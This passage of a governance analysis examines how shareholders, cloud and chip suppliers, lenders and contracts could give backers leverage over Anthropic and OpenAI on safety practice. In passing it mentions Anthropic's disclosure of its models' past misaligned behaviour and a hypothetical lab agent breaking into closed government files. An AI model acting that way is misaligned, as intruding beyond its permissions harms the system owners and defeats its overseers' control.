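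So some people do have direct control over Anthropic, but none of them is an outside backer.

### What 5 per cent buys

Suppose a pension fund wants Anthropic to test its models more thoroughly and buys 5 per cent of the Class A stock. A founder's roughly 240 million shares are 3.2 per cent of the class, so the class has roughly 7.5 billion shares. The fund would need about 375 million, which would cost about $31 billion at the offer price. It would then own a little under 3 per cent of the company and hold about 2.5 per cent of the general vote, because Class A carries 49.9 per cent of that vote.

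The fund can't elect a director or block one. Even if every Class A holder except the founders voted with it, they would have only about 39 per cent of the vote. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, however, the Class F share generally follows the split among the Class A votes, subject to a quorum. The fund's 5 per cent of Class A would then count as roughly 5 per cent of the whole vote. This will seldom happen, because seven founders voting yes or no can't tie unless one abstains or leaves.

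The fund's other rights are more useful. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty. In a listed company, a shareholder needs $2 million of stock to do so, an amount a modest charitable endowment could hold.

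Such a suit would be difficult to win. Directors meet the duty if they make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve, and a decision to release a model on schedule would usually pass. The right to sue probably matters more because it gives directors a reason to keep a careful record of why they released a model and to answer shareholders who ask.

Shareholders can also ask to inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement. Private briefings are harder to get after a listing, because US securities rules stop a listed company from giving important unpublished facts to selected investors unless they agree to keep them confidential. Anthropic therefore can't privately give the fund a worrying test result without such an agreement. The fund still gets everything Anthropic has to publish, including quarterly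 accounts and a list of risks, which opens with its models' past misaligned or unintended behaviour.

An investor with more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting stock must report the stake to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. In February 2025 the regulator's staff indicated that an investor who makes its support for directors conditional on a change of policy may have to file the long form that activist investors use. Large fund managers dislike filing it, so a fund with a stake of around 5 per cent has a reason to press the company less forcefully.

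### Amazon and Google

Amazon owns about 14.6 per cent of Anthropic, more than the seven founders combined, and Google owns about 13.4 per cent. Yet Amazon has less say in the general vote than someone with a single Class A share. The same is true of the seven companies that bought $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the listing: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC.

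Class N stock generally turns into Class A when the holder sells it to an unrelated buyer, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Amazon therefore can't vote its shares, but an unrelated buyer generally could. Selling would be a serious threat, because Amazon has nearly twice as many shares as Anthropic and its founders sold in the listing, and the price would fall for the founders and staff too. But Amazon would bear a large part of the loss itself, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that holders of more than 0.5 per cent have agreed not to sell for up to a year.

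Amazon and Google still have the access that comes with being among Anthropic's largest investors, and their cloud contracts may give them more leverage than their shares do. Holding non-voting stock is not a sufficient excuse under Principle 19, because they accepted those terms and should be trying to increase their leverage. They could reasonably ask for the right to see safety evaluations the next time Anthropic seeks money from them.

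### OpenAI

At OpenAI, too, outside investors own most of the company but do not choose its board. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit that had controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation. After the change, the Foundation held about 26 per cent of the stock, Microsoft held about 27 per cent (then worth about $135 billion), and staff, former staff and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had made part of its investment conditional on the restructuring, and put its share at about 11 per cent at the end of that year. OpenAI has since raised more money, from Amazon and Nvidia among others, so these percentages have changed.

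The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors, so neither a holder of 5 per cent nor Microsoft, with five times as much, can put anybody on the board. Unlike Anthropic's founders, who rely on their voting majority, the Foundation doesn't need to outvote other shareholders to appoint directors.

Delaware's attorney general set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring before she agreed not to oppose it. The Foundation keeps a safety and security committee that can stop a release, and when the company's directors decide a safety question, they must consider the mission and not shareholders' returns. A shareholder worried about a dangerous model can therefore send its evidence to the committee, but can't make it act. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so the Foundation may be slow to disagree with the company. The Foundation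 also gains financially when OpenAI's value rises, whereas Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic.

### Influence without votes

OpenAI's investors had no formal say over who ran the company in November 2023, when its non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the announcement.

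Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Four days after his dismissal, Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes his return to the employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, but says people still dispute exactly what happened.

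The investors' part is hard to separate from the employees'. The employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. But their threat to leave would have been weaker without a company that could employ all of them at once and already had the computing power they needed. Microsoft's influence came largely from being able to replace OpenAI as an employer, which a pension fund with the same number of shares could not have done.

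The episode shows that a backer can change who runs a lab without casting a vote. It is less clear whether this was leverage in Ruggie's sense, because that requires a wrongful practice. An outside review later found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and OpenAI said in its summary of the review that concerns about product safety were not the cause. People who believe the board was protecting the mission will think the investors weakened a safeguard. Either way, nobody has shown that Microsoft used its position to get OpenAI to behave more safely.

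The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent more than a year considering how much influence Microsoft had over OpenAI. British merger law distinguishes between "material influence" over a company's policy, control in practice and outright legal control, and moving up a level can count as a merger. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but didn't control the company. Because Microsoft hadn't moved up a level, the CMA had no power to investigate the partnership as a merger.

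The CMA's March 2025 finding on Microsoft and OpenAI is useful evidence for Principle 19 because the CMA had seen documents that outsiders haven't. Microsoft would now find it difficult to argue that it was a passive investor with no influence over OpenAI. But the CMA was looking at commercial policy, and influence over what a lab sells doesn't prove influence over how it tests its models. In November 2024 the CMA had looked at Google's investment in Anthropic and did not find material influence. Google's stake was non-voting, so a company that wants to avoid merger investigations has a reason to prefer stock that gives it less leverage.

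### When investors push the other way

Early in 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could cut it off from military contractors.

Reuters reported in March, citing unnamed people, that some of Anthropic's investors were pressing it to calm the dispute, and that Amodei had discussed the matter with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic kept both restrictions and sued the government.

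The report doesn't establish that any investor asked Anthropic to give up a restriction, since an investor could want a quieter negotiation and still want the same result. But it shows which way investors tend to push when a lab's principles cost money. An investor that pressed a lab to allow mass surveillance, and succeeded, would be in a worse position under Principle 19 than one that had stayed silent, because it would have contributed to the harm.

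The dispute is weak evidence for the value of Anthropic's share structure. Amodei may have held out because investors couldn't remove him, but he may simply have believed in the restrictions, and the founders' 50.1 per cent share didn't exist yet.

### Does talking to companies work?

Shareholders who can't win votes can still write letters and ask for meetings, which investors call engagement. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015), the best-known study of engagement, uses the records of a large asset manager that pressed US companies on environmental, social and governance matters between 1999 and 2009. The manager approached 613 companies in 2,152 separate sequences of contact and reached its goal in 18 per cent of those sequences. Successful sequences took about a year and a half on average.

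Share prices of companies where investor engagement eventually succeeded rose about 7 per cent more than expected in the year after investors first contacted them. Share prices didn't react when engagement failed. Engagement was more likely to succeed when the company cared about its reputation and had the capacity to make the change.

An 18 per cent success rate is respectable for a method that costs little, but it may overstate the method's effect. The asset manager decided which companies to approach and what counted as success, and some of the companies might have changed anyway.

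Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, avoided this problem with an experiment. An index provider (a company that compiles lists of stocks for funds to follow) wrote to 300 companies chosen at random from more than 1,200, urging them to commit to a science-based climate target. About 21 per cent of them did so, compared with about 16 per cent of the others. Because the selection was random, the gap of about five percentage points is a better estimate of the effect of asking. The effect is small, and many companies were already considering this commitment.

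These results may not carry over to the labs. In *Shareholder Engagement on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance*, Barko, Cremers and Renneboog (2022) examined engagements with 660 companies around the world and found that success was more likely where ownership was less concentrated and growth was slower. Frontier AI labs have more concentrated ownership and faster growth. Managers of an ordinary company may listen to a shareholder's polite letter because the shareholder can vote against them at the next annual meeting, but Anthropic's founders don't have that worry.

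Meta suggests that when one person has majority control, as Mark Zuckerberg does there, other shareholders can be right about a risk and still be unable to get the company to deal with it. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the same subject, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recounts.

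Anthropic doesn't urgently need its shareholders' money either. At the end of September 2026, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and expected to keep about $117 billion more from the share sales, while about $71 billion of its commitments were due within a year. Its longer-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion, so it may need investors again, but an investor's threat to stay out of the next share sale would concern a fairly distant event.

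The finding about reputation is more encouraging. A lab that sells itself as careful has a lot to lose if a respected shareholder publicly calls it careless, partly because its engineers will read the criticism and can easily find other jobs. A shareholder engaging with Anthropic also needs to convince only a few people, since four founders can carry the general vote and a majority of the trustees can decide how the Trust uses its power over the board. If one of these founders or trustees already agrees with the shareholder, a well-argued letter might achieve more than it would at a company with thousands of indifferent owners.

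### Do weak shareholder rights protect safety?

Anthropic's founders argue that commercial pressure is itself a danger. In their letter to investors, they reserve the option to move more slowly than they could if that makes the company's systems safer, even if it puts them at a competitive disadvantage. They cite a model they initially held back from wide release because of its cyber capabilities. Shareholders with real voting power might replace directors who did this too often. The OpenAI crisis gives the argument some support, since it suggests that even investors without votes can overpower a board that opposes them.

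The structure protects the founders from other people's interest in growth but not from their own. They are large shareholders, with about $20 billion of stock each at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which weakens the temptation to pursue growth, but they also have the pride of founders and want to win the race.

The founders' share may not have been necessary either. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared successive drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the first had no founder share. Control lay with the Trust, which already prevented investors from choosing most of the board. The founders' share, added later, gave them the remaining three seats and the final say on shareholder proposals. This makes a hostile merger harder, and an acquirer could be much less careful than the founders. But it also means that outside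 shareholders cannot win a vote asking the company for more information about safety.

The strength of the case therefore depends on whether the founders are more cautious than the shareholders they are shutting out. Most shareholders want returns, and those who care about catastrophic risk are probably a small minority. As long as the founders are more careful than the average investor, weak shareholder votes are likely to make Anthropic somewhat safer. Outsiders can't easily check whether the founders are still more careful, and thezvi's reading of the filing is not reassuring. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he regards the Trust as a good governance body more than an AI safety body.

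A lab can keep its shareholders informed and still be protected from pressure to go faster. Shareholders can use votes to speed up or slow down a lab, but they can't use a right to see an independent safety report to force a release. Backers such as Amazon and Google could accept non-voting stock and still insist on seeing such a report, and a lab whose founders are sincere about safety would have little reason to refuse.

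## Commercial leverage and who depends on whom

Commercial leverage is the power to change a partner's conduct by giving it business, withholding business or changing the price. It covers factor (c) in Box 6 (the company's share of the partner's business) and the part of factor (d) that concerns future business. Amazon can't vote its shares in Anthropic, but it has commercial leverage because it rents servers to Anthropic and brings in customers for Claude, and it could do less of both.

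How much of it a backer has over a lab depends on three things:

1. how much the lab needs what the backer provides;
2. how quickly the lab could replace it;
3. how much the backer needs the lab.

A caterer at OpenAI's offices has no commercial leverage, because OpenAI could replace it within a week. A company that supplies half of a lab's servers may have a great deal of leverage, unless the lab is also its main customer.

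The United Nations Interpretive Guide treats a relationship as crucial to a company if the partner provides something essential that the company can't reasonably get elsewhere. The Guide uses this test for a different purpose, but applying it from the lab's side shows how much a seller could achieve by withholding its product.

Leverage also depends on what the backer asks for. Anthropic might give its safety test results to a minor supplier that asked for them, but refuse to delay a major release by three months even for its largest supplier. So a backer with modest leverage can still get small changes, and it makes sense to start with those.

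### Anthropic's suppliers of computing power

Anthropic had about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases when it went public, nearly all for computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). The table shows the largest suppliers. Most of the amounts come from *Future in motion*, by Muppidi and Huang of the New York Times, but the Broadcom and Nscale figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The percentages are approximate because Anthropic revised its prospectus several times.

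| Supplier | Commitment | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of chips designed by Google) | about $161 billion | 18% |
| Google | $121 billion | 13% |
| SpaceX | up to $121 billion | 13% |
| Amazon | $110 billion | 12% |
| Microsoft | $45 billion | 5% |
| Fluidstack, Nscale and Lambda (smaller computing companies) | about $136 billion | 15% |

No single supplier provides as much as a fifth of Anthropic's planned computing. But Google's position is stronger than its own row suggests, because the equipment Anthropic leases through Broadcom runs on Google's chips, known as TPUs. Together the two rows come to about 31 per cent of planned computing, which would be at risk if Google stopped developing TPUs or kept the best ones for its own models.

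Anthropic depends heavily on getting enough computing power. In September 2026, Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, called finding enough of it "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress." The company told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, it also warned that it could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026).

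Replacing a supplier of computing capacity is slow because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before using it. It can rent some at short notice, but usually at a higher price. Smaller computing companies, often called neoclouds, can sometimes deliver sooner than Amazon or Microsoft because they already have land and power. Anthropic has also written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). This makes it easier to switch between kinds of chips, but doesn't help if no supplier has any to spare.

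If a supplier withdrew a tenth of Anthropic's computing capacity, Anthropic could keep serving its customers by slowing its research. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion computing bill on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides computing between customers and research, so this is a guess, but a lab short of servers would probably protect its income first. Slower research would be more useful than lost income to a backer worried about how quickly Anthropic is developing new models.

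The suppliers differ most in how much they need Anthropic. Microsoft needs it least, since it has more demand for its servers than it can meet. But Microsoft probably has little leverage, because it accounts for only 5 per cent of Anthropic's commitments and only started supplying under this deal in November 2026.

Amazon could also rent its servers to other customers, but its stake in Anthropic gives it another reason not to harm the company. The stake was worth about $159 billion at the offer price, more than Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon for computing until 2036. Amazon had invested around $8 billion from 2023 onwards and another $5 billion in the spring of 2026, and could invest up to $20 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). If a dispute cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth, Amazon's stake would lose about $16 billion in value, roughly what Amazon would receive from the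 computing contract in a year and a half.

Broadcom has tied itself to Anthropic even more closely. In October 2026 three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of what is still owed, Broadcom has to cover the gap. Its maximum loss is about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA pointed out that the equipment would be harder to lease to another company because fewer companies can use TPUs than Nvidia's chips. Google could at least use returned TPUs for its own models. Broadcom has the largest row in the table, but a threat to withdraw would not be very credible.

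### SpaceX and Anthropic in numbers

SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, rents Anthropic computing power in Memphis, Tennessee. The contracts are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, about 13 per cent of Anthropic's total commitments. The relationship looks much bigger for SpaceX, which disclosed that one unnamed customer provided 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg, citing one anonymous source, identified the customer as Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026).

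The 13 per cent and 34.5 per cent figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that SpaceX depends on Anthropic nearly three times as much as Anthropic depends on SpaceX. The first is the most that Anthropic might pay SpaceX over about three years, divided by everything Anthropic has promised its suppliers, in some cases until 2045. The second is what one customer paid SpaceX in three months, divided by all of SpaceX's sales in those months. Long contracts with other suppliers lower the first figure without making Anthropic any less reliant on SpaceX today. The first figure also isn't a true share, because Anthropic can leave the SpaceX contracts at 90 days' notice from early 2027, so its stated total probably doesn't include the full $120.5 billion.

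A better comparison uses the third quarter for both companies. SpaceX's revenue was $14.58 billion (Khaleej Times, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, 2026), so Anthropic paid it about $5 billion. Anthropic's computing bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter. For the third quarter, Reuters reported "an additional $5 billion", as carried in *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). This must be an increase over the second quarter rather than the whole bill, since the same article says that Anthropic earned less revenue per dollar of computing than before. The third-quarter bill was therefore about $10.6 billion, and SpaceX received nearly half of it.

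The estimate is rough because the two companies may record the same payment at different times, and it relies on Bloomberg's source being right. But Anthropic's current dependence on SpaceX is clearly much greater than 13 per cent, and probably greater than SpaceX's dependence on Anthropic.

If the contracts ended suddenly, Anthropic would be worse off than SpaceX for the first few months. It would lose perhaps half of the computing it pays for, and replacing it would take a year or more. SpaceX would lose about $5 billion a quarter but keep the chips. It could rent them to others, as it already does to Google for about $920 million a month, or use them for its own Grok models.

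Losing Anthropic would still hurt SpaceX. Anthropic's payments made up about two-thirds of the SpaceX AI division's $7.56 billion in sales, and the division made only $431 million in operating profit, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*. Most of the costs would continue without Anthropic, because SpaceX has already bought the chips. It spent $19.6 billion on capital investment in the quarter, largely for computing, as Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, now seems to value the companies renting its chips above some of his own AI projects. He told engineers that wasting chips is a firing offence because Anthropic and Google pay billions to rent them, according to Udinmwen's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (2026).

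The balance will probably shift during 2027, and by the end of the year SpaceX may well have more to lose from a break than Anthropic does. Anthropic's payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, expected in December 2026. If the rest of SpaceX's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would then account for about half of the total. Meanwhile Anthropic expects its first AMD chips and more equipment through Broadcom, and aims to double its total computing capacity.

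SpaceX has commercial leverage over Anthropic, and the winter of 2026–27 is a good time to use it. SpaceX could reasonably ask to see the results of safety tests on models trained in Memphis. A request that Anthropic slow down would be less persuasive, since SpaceX develops rival models and Musk has publicly mocked Anthropic's fears about superintelligence.

Principle 19 also applies to Anthropic. Anthropic is SpaceX's customer, so factor (c) fits without being reversed. If pollution from the Memphis data centres harmed people living nearby, Anthropic would be directly linked to that harm, and it could do a lot about it because it provides a third of SpaceX's revenue.

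### Customers who come through the cloud companies

Cloud providers also sell Claude to their own customers. In 2025, 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales, about $2.16 billion, went through Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). That share was 11 per cent in 2023 and 32 per cent in 2024. Cloud marketplaces, now including Microsoft's, accounted for 48 per cent of sales in the first half of 2026 (Financial Express, 2026).

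The providers took about 16 cents in fees from each dollar of the 2025 sales. They were also responsible for collecting 60 per cent of the $909 million that Anthropic's customers owed it at the end of that year, so a dispute with them could delay payments as well as sales.

Anthropic could replace this channel more easily than it could replace servers. Its contracts are with the customers, and some of them would presumably follow Claude to Anthropic's own service, though nobody outside the companies knows how many. A business that runs everything on Amazon might choose another model from Amazon's list.

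The sales channel is still the better tool for changing conduct, because a provider can use it in small steps. A cloud provider worried about one new model can leave that model off its list until Anthropic shows it the safety tests, and keep selling the others. Withdrawing servers, by contrast, could interrupt work for thousands of businesses that have done nothing wrong.

It can also offer a reward. Suppose the providers still charge 16 cents on the dollar but agree to charge 12 cents to any lab that lets independent testers examine its models before release. In the first half of 2026, about $7.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, so the discount would have saved it over $300 million. Independent testing would probably cost a small fraction of that, so most labs would accept.

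The providers would lose that fee income. They also have reason to hesitate because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models themselves, and Anthropic has warned investors that they could favour their own products. If Google refused to list a new Claude model on safety grounds while promoting its own models, Anthropic and competition authorities would suspect a commercial motive. A provider can largely answer this suspicion by publishing its conditions and applying them to its own models too.

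### New money

Investors and lenders have commercial leverage when a lab needs more money, and Anthropic has enough cash that it doesn't need any now. Even before it went public, it held all but about $9 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised, according to the filing that thezvi quotes.

Anthropic's need for financing could return, though. The five largest computing deals that Tom's Hardware examined would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. At the end of October, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion. Revenue is growing fast enough to close that gap, but Anthropic has warned that it may need new financing sooner than it expects. If growth stalled, investors' leverage would rise quickly.

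OpenAI was in a weaker position in the autumn of 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites two people who told Reuters that OpenAI was moving quickly to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic's listing. It was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money. OpenAI declined to comment. An investor considering a large part of that round could have asked for regular reports on safety incidents and had some chance of getting them. Once it had invested, its leverage would fall, because OpenAI would have the money and the investor would want a good price at OpenAI's own listing, expected as early as 2027.

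OpenAI can also choose among investors. If ten funds want to join a funding round and one insists on safety reports, OpenAI can leave that one out. An investor's leverage depends on how much of the round it would fill and how many others want to invest.

Some backers already attach conditions to their money. Anthropic may pay some of its lease costs to Broadcom by issuing up to $42 billion in notes convertible into shares. Google and AMD have tied part of their funding to Anthropic leasing or installing their equipment. These conditions help the backers sell chips, but a supplier that can make its money depend on a data centre opening could also make it depend on an independent safety test.

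Lenders have some influence further up the chain, since many of Anthropic's suppliers borrow to buy chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, explains that a long lease with Anthropic gives these lenders a predictable income and that the chips serve as collateral. Anthropic has only a short record of earnings, so the lenders also want support from companies like Broadcom and Google. Anthropic says that if this financing became unavailable, suppliers might deliver its capacity late, in smaller amounts or not at all. Before signing, a lender can ask what Anthropic does to prevent harm, but after it has paid for the chips, it mostly needs Anthropic to keep paying the rent.

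### Chips sold and chips rented

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reports. SpaceX owns the chips, and Musk has said he wanted the flexibility to take them back if SpaceX needed them. Nvidia made the chips but can't take them back. If it learned that Anthropic was using them to train a dangerous model, it could only affect what SpaceX or Anthropic could buy next.

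The main difference between selling hardware and renting it is that a company renting out chips is paid every month and can withhold access in any month. A seller loses control of the chips at delivery, and they will keep working for years even if it comes to object to the buyer.

Future supply can still give a manufacturer considerable leverage. A lab that plans to double its computing in a year will need more hardware, and so will the cloud providers it rents from. While demand exceeds supply, the manufacturer decides who waits. It can use this leverage without refusing an order, because moving a delivery from March to September may be enough to delay the customer's next model.

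A delay only changes conduct if the customer knows the reason for it. If Nvidia quietly moved a careless lab down the queue, the lab would blame the shortage and change nothing. Nvidia would have to say that it wanted better testing and explain how the lab could regain its place. It would then be publicly judging its customers' safety practices, which few companies that sell to all the rival labs would want to do.

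Nvidia's leverage also varies with the lab. A lab that trains only on Nvidia chips can't switch suppliers in the short term. Anthropic can move work to chips from Google, Amazon or AMD, if it can get them. AMD has even less leverage over Anthropic, because it wants Anthropic as a customer so much that it agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock while supplying it with chips expected to be worth more than $20 billion.

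A backer can be essential to a lab and still have almost no practical way to influence it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the advanced chips, would be the hardest supplier to replace, and Anthropic lists its dependence on TSMC as a business risk. But TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and others, which sell or rent them to many customers, so it can't easily withhold chips from one lab without disrupting everybody else's supply. It also knows very little about what each lab does with the chips.

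### When a rival fills the gap

Companies often defend a sale by saying that somebody else would have made it. If Lambda refused to rent servers to Anthropic until Anthropic improved its testing, and Nscale supplied them instead, the testing would stay the same. By Ruggie's definition, Lambda would have no leverage, since it couldn't change the practice.

But rivals rarely fill a gap instantly and at the same price. A supplier has leverage as long as replacing it would cost the lab more than complying. Suppose Lambda wants Anthropic to run a test that costs $5 million and delays a release by two weeks. Anthropic might refuse if another company could provide equivalent servers tomorrow, but running the test would cost much less than going six months without them. Rivals therefore limit what a supplier can demand, though the shortage of 2026 lets suppliers demand more than they could in a glut.

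The substitution argument is stronger when one considers who gets the servers a supplier takes back. In a shortage, someone will want them immediately. If SpaceX stopped renting to Anthropic because it thought advanced AI was dangerous, the chips might go to Google or to SpaceX's own Grok. The total amount of dangerous work would be about the same, and it could increase if the new user was less careful. A supplier should consider this before it withdraws. The objection is weaker against a threat that works, because then Anthropic improves its testing and keeps the chips.

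Under Principle 19, Lambda should look for more leverage even where refusal would be useless, for example by finding out whether Nscale would ask for the same test.

### Evidence from clothing factories

No published study has measured whether suppliers' pressure changes how AI labs behave. The closest good evidence concerns the American clothing company Gap and the factories that make its clothes. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) uses records from more than a thousand factories between 2010 and 2019. Gap's auditors rated working conditions at each factory, but for some years the ratings had no connection to the sourcing department, which decides where to place orders. In 2016 Gap linked the ratings to sourcing decisions, so a factory with a bad rating risked losing business.

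Amengual and Distelhorst (2025), in *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance*, compared factories supplying Gap whose audit results fell just on either side of the line between two ratings. These factories were nearly identical, so if the ones just below the line later improved more, the worse rating was probably the reason. When Gap relied on cooperation alone, a worse rating led to no improvement. Once Gap threatened penalties, a worse rating raised a factory's probability of passing later audits by 22 percentage points.

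This effect is large, and much larger than the five-percentage-point gap that letters to companies produced in the climate experiment. It also counts against Dickson's proposal to rely on partnership alone. But the study measures whether factories passed audits, and some may have learned to pass without treating workers much better. The result also applies mainly to factories near the cutoff, not to the worst ones.

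The gains were largest among factories that were in very competitive markets or had long relationships with Gap, according to the Rotman School of Management, where Distelhorst works. The first finding fits the test of dependence well, because a factory with many competitors can easily lose Gap's orders to one of them.

There is less evidence for rewards, largely because buyers seldom offer them. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* examined another retailer with a strong reputation for dealing with labour problems. The retailer dropped factories with poor records but didn't give more orders to those that improved. If anything, factories whose standards got worse tended to get more orders. Amengual and Distelhorst (2019) suggest in a draft of this study that stable trading relationships can make it harder to use orders as pressure. A long relationship may therefore make a factory fear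 a threat more, but make the buyer less willing to carry it out.

Backers of AI labs could easily repeat the retailer's mistake. Cloud companies and chipmakers give more capacity to the labs that grow fastest, and a lab may grow faster by testing less. To favour careful labs, a backer would have to make some of that capacity depend on testing.

The Gap result would probably be weaker for AI labs. Gap could replace almost any factory, whereas the companies supplying AI labs compete to win them as customers and often own shares in them. AI labs also have no agreed audit comparable to a factory inspection. Still, a cloud provider could copy much of what Gap did after 2016. It could publish the safety tests it expects, check at fixed intervals whether a lab has run them, and give its sales staff the results before they offer the lab more servers.

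## Contractual leverage

To treat AI labs as Gap treated its factories, a cloud provider would need each lab to accept the tests, the checks and the penalty for failing them. Companies usually agree on these in a contract, and the terms of the contract are factor (b) in Box 6.

Question 45 of the United Nations Interpretive Guide explains how contract terms affect leverage. A clause that requires a partner to respect human rights, or rewards it for doing so, makes the partner easier to press later. A contract can also reduce leverage if its terms raise the risk or stop the company from addressing that risk. A promise adds little without reasonable evidence that the partner is willing and able to keep it. Suppose a lab promised a cloud provider that its model would never give a harmful answer. The lab would break the promise almost immediately, and the provider would have to ignore the breach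 or cut off a customer that had done nothing unusual. A promise to report any agent that got into someone else's systems would be more useful, because the lab could keep it.

The best time to get such a promise is before the relationship starts. If a possible partner has been involved in abuses, the Guide advises a company to work out first whether it could reduce them, and to try to secure the necessary leverage through the contract. A company that can't do so would be unwise to go ahead. Any company that signed a new contract with OpenAI after the Medicare episode was arguably in this position. Shift adds that accepting a role with little control when harm was foreseeable may suggest that a company contributed to the harm by omission. A backer with a weak contract could then owe the victims a remedy.

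Backers of AI labs may hold several types of term.

| Holder | Term | Trigger | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Condition for borrowing | The lab asks for money | Refuse to pay it out |
| Bank or bondholder | Covenant | The lab breaks a promise | Renegotiate, or demand repayment |
| Cloud provider | Rules on use | The lab uses the servers for something forbidden | Suspend some or all of the service |
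| Cloud provider | Termination on notice | None needed | Leave after the notice period |
| Chip supplier | Software licence | Use outside the licence | Withdraw the licence or support |
| Shareholder | Staged funding | A missed date or milestone | Pay less, or nothing |

### Credit lines

A credit line lets a company borrow when it chooses, up to a limit. In October 2024, nine banks gave OpenAI a three-year, $4 billion line without requiring collateral. Anthropic got a five-year, $2.5 billion line in May 2025.

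Each time a company borrows on a bank credit line, it normally has to confirm that what it told the banks is still true and that it isn't in default. If it can't, the banks can refuse to lend. The company also has to keep its covenants, which typically require it to send the banks its accounts, obey the law and limit other debt. The contract lists events of default, such as a missed payment or a broken covenant that the company doesn't fix in time. After one of these, the banks can cancel the line and demand repayment.

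Banks often prefer to forgive a breach in return for concessions. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012) found that US companies that had broken financial covenants went on to cut investment and acquisitions, and were more likely to replace their chief executives. So lenders can change how a company is run long before it misses a payment.

Banks have much less leverage over the labs. Standard loan covenants cover finances and legal compliance, so releasing a badly tested model doesn't breach them. If a lab's agent gets into closed government files, the lab may have broken its promise to obey the law, but banks usually have to show a serious effect on the borrower's business before they can act. Anthropic could also do without its banks, since its whole $2.5 billion credit line is less than 2 per cent of the cash and short-term investments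 it held at the end of June 2026.

Several banks usually share a credit line, which makes it harder for any one of them to act. Banks holding more than half of the commitments generally have to agree before the group can demand repayment. One bank acts as agent, but it mostly passes on payments and messages, so every bank can assume that another has asked the difficult questions. Shift points out that each bank keeps its own responsibility, whoever carried out the checks.

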